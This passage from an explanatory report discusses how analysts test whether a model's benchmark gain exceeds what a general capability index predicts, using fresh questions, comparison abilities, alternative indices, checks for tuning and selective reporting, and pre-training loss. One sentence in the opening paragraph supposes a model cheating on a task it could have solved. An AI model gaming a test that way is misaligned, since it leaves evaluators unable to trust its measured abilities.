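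The analyst still believes that models' abilities are uneven, and attributes the null result mainly to the method and the tasks. All of METR's tasks are scored automatically, and most come from software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. If automatic scoring makes tasks easy for models, comparing these tasks with one another can't show it, because they are all scored that way. The yes-or-no marks were also coarse, and if a model cheated on a task it could have solved, that would have distorted the residuals. The result doesn't rule out the popular explanation, but it is a reason to be sceptical when someone uses that explanation for a particular model's excess only after seeing the scores.

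Fresh tasks address the narrower suspicion that a model has already seen the questions, which can happen without any intention to cheat. An earlier audit of 255 studies, cited in *Frontier Lag*, found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to the models behind ChatGPT in about a year. A company that trains on its users' conversations could pick up test questions that way.

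The analyst writes fresh questions to the same specification and runs both old and new models on them. The older models let the analyst separate a difference in difficulty from familiarity with the original questions. Suppose a new model has a residual of 1.0 on the original questions, where it scores 90%, and scores 80% on the fresh ones, a fall of 0.81 in log-odds. If models that predate the original questions also fall, by 0.30, the fresh questions are harder by that amount. The remaining 0.51 probably reflects familiarity, and the new model's residual on the fresh questions is about 0.5.

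Annual competitions are a ready source of new questions, and the transcript study used the American competition AIME from 2024, 2025 and 2026. Open research problems guard better against memorisation, because nobody has published their answers. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes giving models open mathematics problems for more than a year, until one of them began to produce what he calls groundbreaking results. Those results are good evidence of a real gain in mathematics, but they can't show an excess gain, because there is no earlier curve from which to predict how many open problems a model with a given index value should solve.

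Analysts can also use a comparison ability, one they expect a change in training not to affect. Suppose a developer says it has trained a model specifically on hacking, and the model's log-odds on a hacking test rise by 1.1 more than the index predicts. On a legal drafting test run in the same harness, they rise by 0.5 more than predicted. A better harness or an underestimated index value would push both results above the prediction, so a fairer estimate of the gain specific to hacking is 0.6. The comparison works only if the training does not affect the comparison ability. If practice at hacking also makes a model more careful with long documents, subtracting the 0.5 removes part of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

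### Replacing the index

An excess might also disappear when the analyst switches to another general index. The residuals should still be in log-odds, and the analyst has to refit the line for each index because a point can represent a different amount of improvement on each scale. Refitting removes the difference between two indices if one is a stretched version of the other, but not if the relative distances between models differ.

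Anthropic's AECI and the public ECI appear to disagree in this way. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by the Chinese news site IT之家, puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 140 on the AECI, while *Frontier Lag* lists it at 142 on the public index. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) cites an AECI of 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, and a reader's reply gives a public value of 173.

| Model | AECI | Public ECI |
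|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 140 | 142 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 153 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 179.4 | 173 |

Opus 4.6 is about 13 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet on both indices. From Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.2, the AECI rises by 26 points and the public index by 18. Suppose that, for the earlier models, each index point corresponded to a gain of 0.10 in log-odds on some ability, and that Opus 4.6 scored 50%. The predicted score for Fable 5.2 would then be 93% using the AECI and 86% using the public index. An actual score of 90% would be below the AECI prediction but above the public index prediction.

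Some of this disagreement may not be real. The AECI value for Opus 4.6 comes from a chart, and Anthropic has changed the benchmarks behind the index. The same reply to Lifland notes that the system card for the related model Claude Mythos 5.2 gives it 177.12, and suggests that Anthropic may have used different weights. But there are also reasons to expect the two indices to diverge for the most capable models. Epoch AI notes that results on harder benchmarks reveal more about general capability. When a leading model has nearly saturated most public benchmarks, its score depends on the few hard ones left, and Anthropic can add its own benchmarks to its index.

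*Frontier Lag* used checks of this kind in a study of how far the models tested in academic papers lag behind the best model available at the time of testing. Its main scale is the ECI. To check how sensitive its results are to that choice, it also uses the Artificial Analysis index and the Elo ratings of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. On the ECI, the median gap was 10.45 points and was growing by 4.07 points a year.

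The gap should be positive on any index, because the best available model is by definition the one with the highest value, so finding a positive gap after swapping the index tests very little. Checking whether the gap is still growing on another index is a more demanding test. The paper also found that abstracts increasingly draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the specific models tested, and that this held among papers whose models appear on each of the alternative scales. The trend is therefore not confined to papers with ECI values, though this result doesn't test whether the scales agree about the size of the gap.

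The paper's use of estimated test dates also mattered a great deal. Most papers don't give the date of their tests, so the researchers had to estimate it. In the 746 papers that state a date and whose models have an ECI value, the median gap was 3.52 points, a third of the main figure. This doesn't prove that the estimated dates were wrong, because papers that report dates may also choose models more carefully. Still, replacing the index isn't enough when the comparison also depends on an uncertain date.

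In comparisons between individual models, changing the index often has a modest effect, which matters only if the excess is small. Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the ECI, but the two tied on the Artificial Analysis index. At a slope of 0.10 log-odds per point, two points correspond to 0.2 in log-odds. If Astra's odds of success on some test were 1.5 times those of Fable 5.1, its lead would be about 0.4 in log-odds. The difference in ECI would account for about half of that lead, and the Artificial Analysis index would account for none of it.

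### Tuning and selective reporting

All general indices depend on benchmarks that developers know about. If a developer tunes a model to one benchmark, the model shows a false excess there. Tuning to the benchmarks in the index creates a false shortfall on other tests. Suppose such tuning adds three points to a model's index value without improving its broader abilities. On a private test with a slope of 0.10 where the model should score 50%, the predicted score rises to 57%, so an actual score of 50% looks like a weakness.

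Selective reporting can produce a similar bias without changing the model. Suppose a developer runs ten mathematics benchmarks and publishes the five best results. If scores scatter around the prediction by 0.35 in log-odds, as in the invented regression example, the published five will exceed the prediction by an average of 0.26 through luck. At a slope of 0.10, that is 2.6 index points, as large as many of the gaps between models' domain indices and their general ones. If the developer leaves out only the two worst results, the bias is about 0.11 in log-odds. An independent tester who runs all ten benchmarks removes this bias.

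An analyst can look for signs of tuning by fitting the index twice, once with benchmarks that came out before the model and once with those that came out afterwards. The developer can't have tuned the model to a benchmark that didn't exist yet. If the older benchmarks give a model 165 and the newer ones give it 161, tuning might explain the four-point gap. But people who write benchmarks often discard questions that current models can answer, which also lowers those models' scores. The case for tuning is more convincing if other models of the same age don't show the same drop.

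### Pre-training loss as an outside yardstick

Pre-training loss is a measure of progress that doesn't use benchmarks. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and only later teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. The loss measures how well the model predicts text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(probability) for the tokens that actually come next, so lower is better. OpenAI calls this quantity log-perplexity.

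Companies normally keep their loss figures secret. OpenAI published its own on 22 November 2026, according to the Chinese publication 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to solve open mathematics problems about 0.76. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability (geometric mean) that each model gave to the correct token was 37%, 40% and 47% respectively. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of training.

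The test isn't a set of scored questions, so practising for well-known benchmarks should do little to improve the result. Pachocki also expects loss to stay informative after today's benchmarks stop being useful, and proposes using it to set shared limits on development. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by presenting Anthropic's own loss curve and arguing that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

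The main drawback also rules out using it as the only yardstick for excess gains. Reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training, can improve a model greatly without changing its pre-training loss. IT之家 reports the figures that Kaplan used for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

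GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but a lower index value than both reasoning models, o1 and o3. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3.

From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, neither of which is a reasoning model, loss fell by 0.028 and the AECI rose by 10 points. At that rate, the fall in loss of 0.002 from GPT-4o to o3 should correspond to a rise of less than one point, but the AECI rose by 22. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, those 22 points predict a gain of 4.6 in log-odds, while the fall in loss predicts a gain of about 0.15. An analyst who measured general capability by loss would therefore call almost the whole gain excessive, whichever field the benchmark tested, even though o3 was more capable than GPT-4o in general.

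Kaplan's figures for Claude models are close to what we would get from an experiment in which one copy of a model received extra training and another didn't. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their AECI values were 130, 133 and 140. If they started from equally good pre-trained models, as the losses suggest, then later training raised the general index by ten points. But that training covered several skills, so we can't tell from these figures whether training in one would have improved the others.

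A reader commenting on Lifland's post inferred from Kaplan's graph that Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5 share the same pre-training. If that is right, later training explains why Mythos 5's odds of completing an attack on CyScenarioBench were 1.4 times those of Mythos Preview. To tell whether that training helped hacking in particular, one would need to know how much it improved the model in other fields.

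Comparing loss between companies is harder. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's point that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, because each company uses its own test data and units. Microsoft compared its MAI-2 Base model directly by running it on OpenAI's test set with the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports a result of 0.819, about level with the pre-trained version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

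Even within OpenAI's own series, the losses may not all be in the same units, because the company switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer put 10% more text into each token, an equally good model's loss would rise from 0.91 to 1.00, an increase slightly larger than the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI may have corrected for this, but thezvi reports concern that it did not. Measuring loss per byte of text instead of per token would avoid the problem.

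The size of an improvement in loss is also hard to judge without knowing the lowest possible loss. No model can predict text perfectly, because people could often have written something else. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code were 0.3, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about a quarter of the avoidable error, but if it were 0.6, the same fall would have removed almost half. OpenAI acknowledges that it doesn't know this floor, and expects ever smaller improvements in loss to correspond to larger gains in capability as models approach it.

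Loss is also not neutral between fields, because a model trained on more code will predict OpenAI's code better, whatever its ability in biology or law. Pachocki notes that code is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on. So far, the link he draws between a loss of 0.76 and the results in mathematics is only a correlation. thezvi questions whether the lower loss caused the jump, since almost everything about the models improves over time.

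Loss is more useful for checking a general gain. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 had a much lower loss and a much higher capability score than earlier models. Its AECI was 186.3, about seven points above Fable 5.2. Benchmark tuning alone probably doesn't explain that rise, since it wouldn't be expected to lower the loss. This check might not stay reliable if regulators or companies adopted loss as a limit. Developers would then have a reason to keep the measured loss high and improve their models through reinforcement learning instead, a risk Kaplan raises in IT之家's account.
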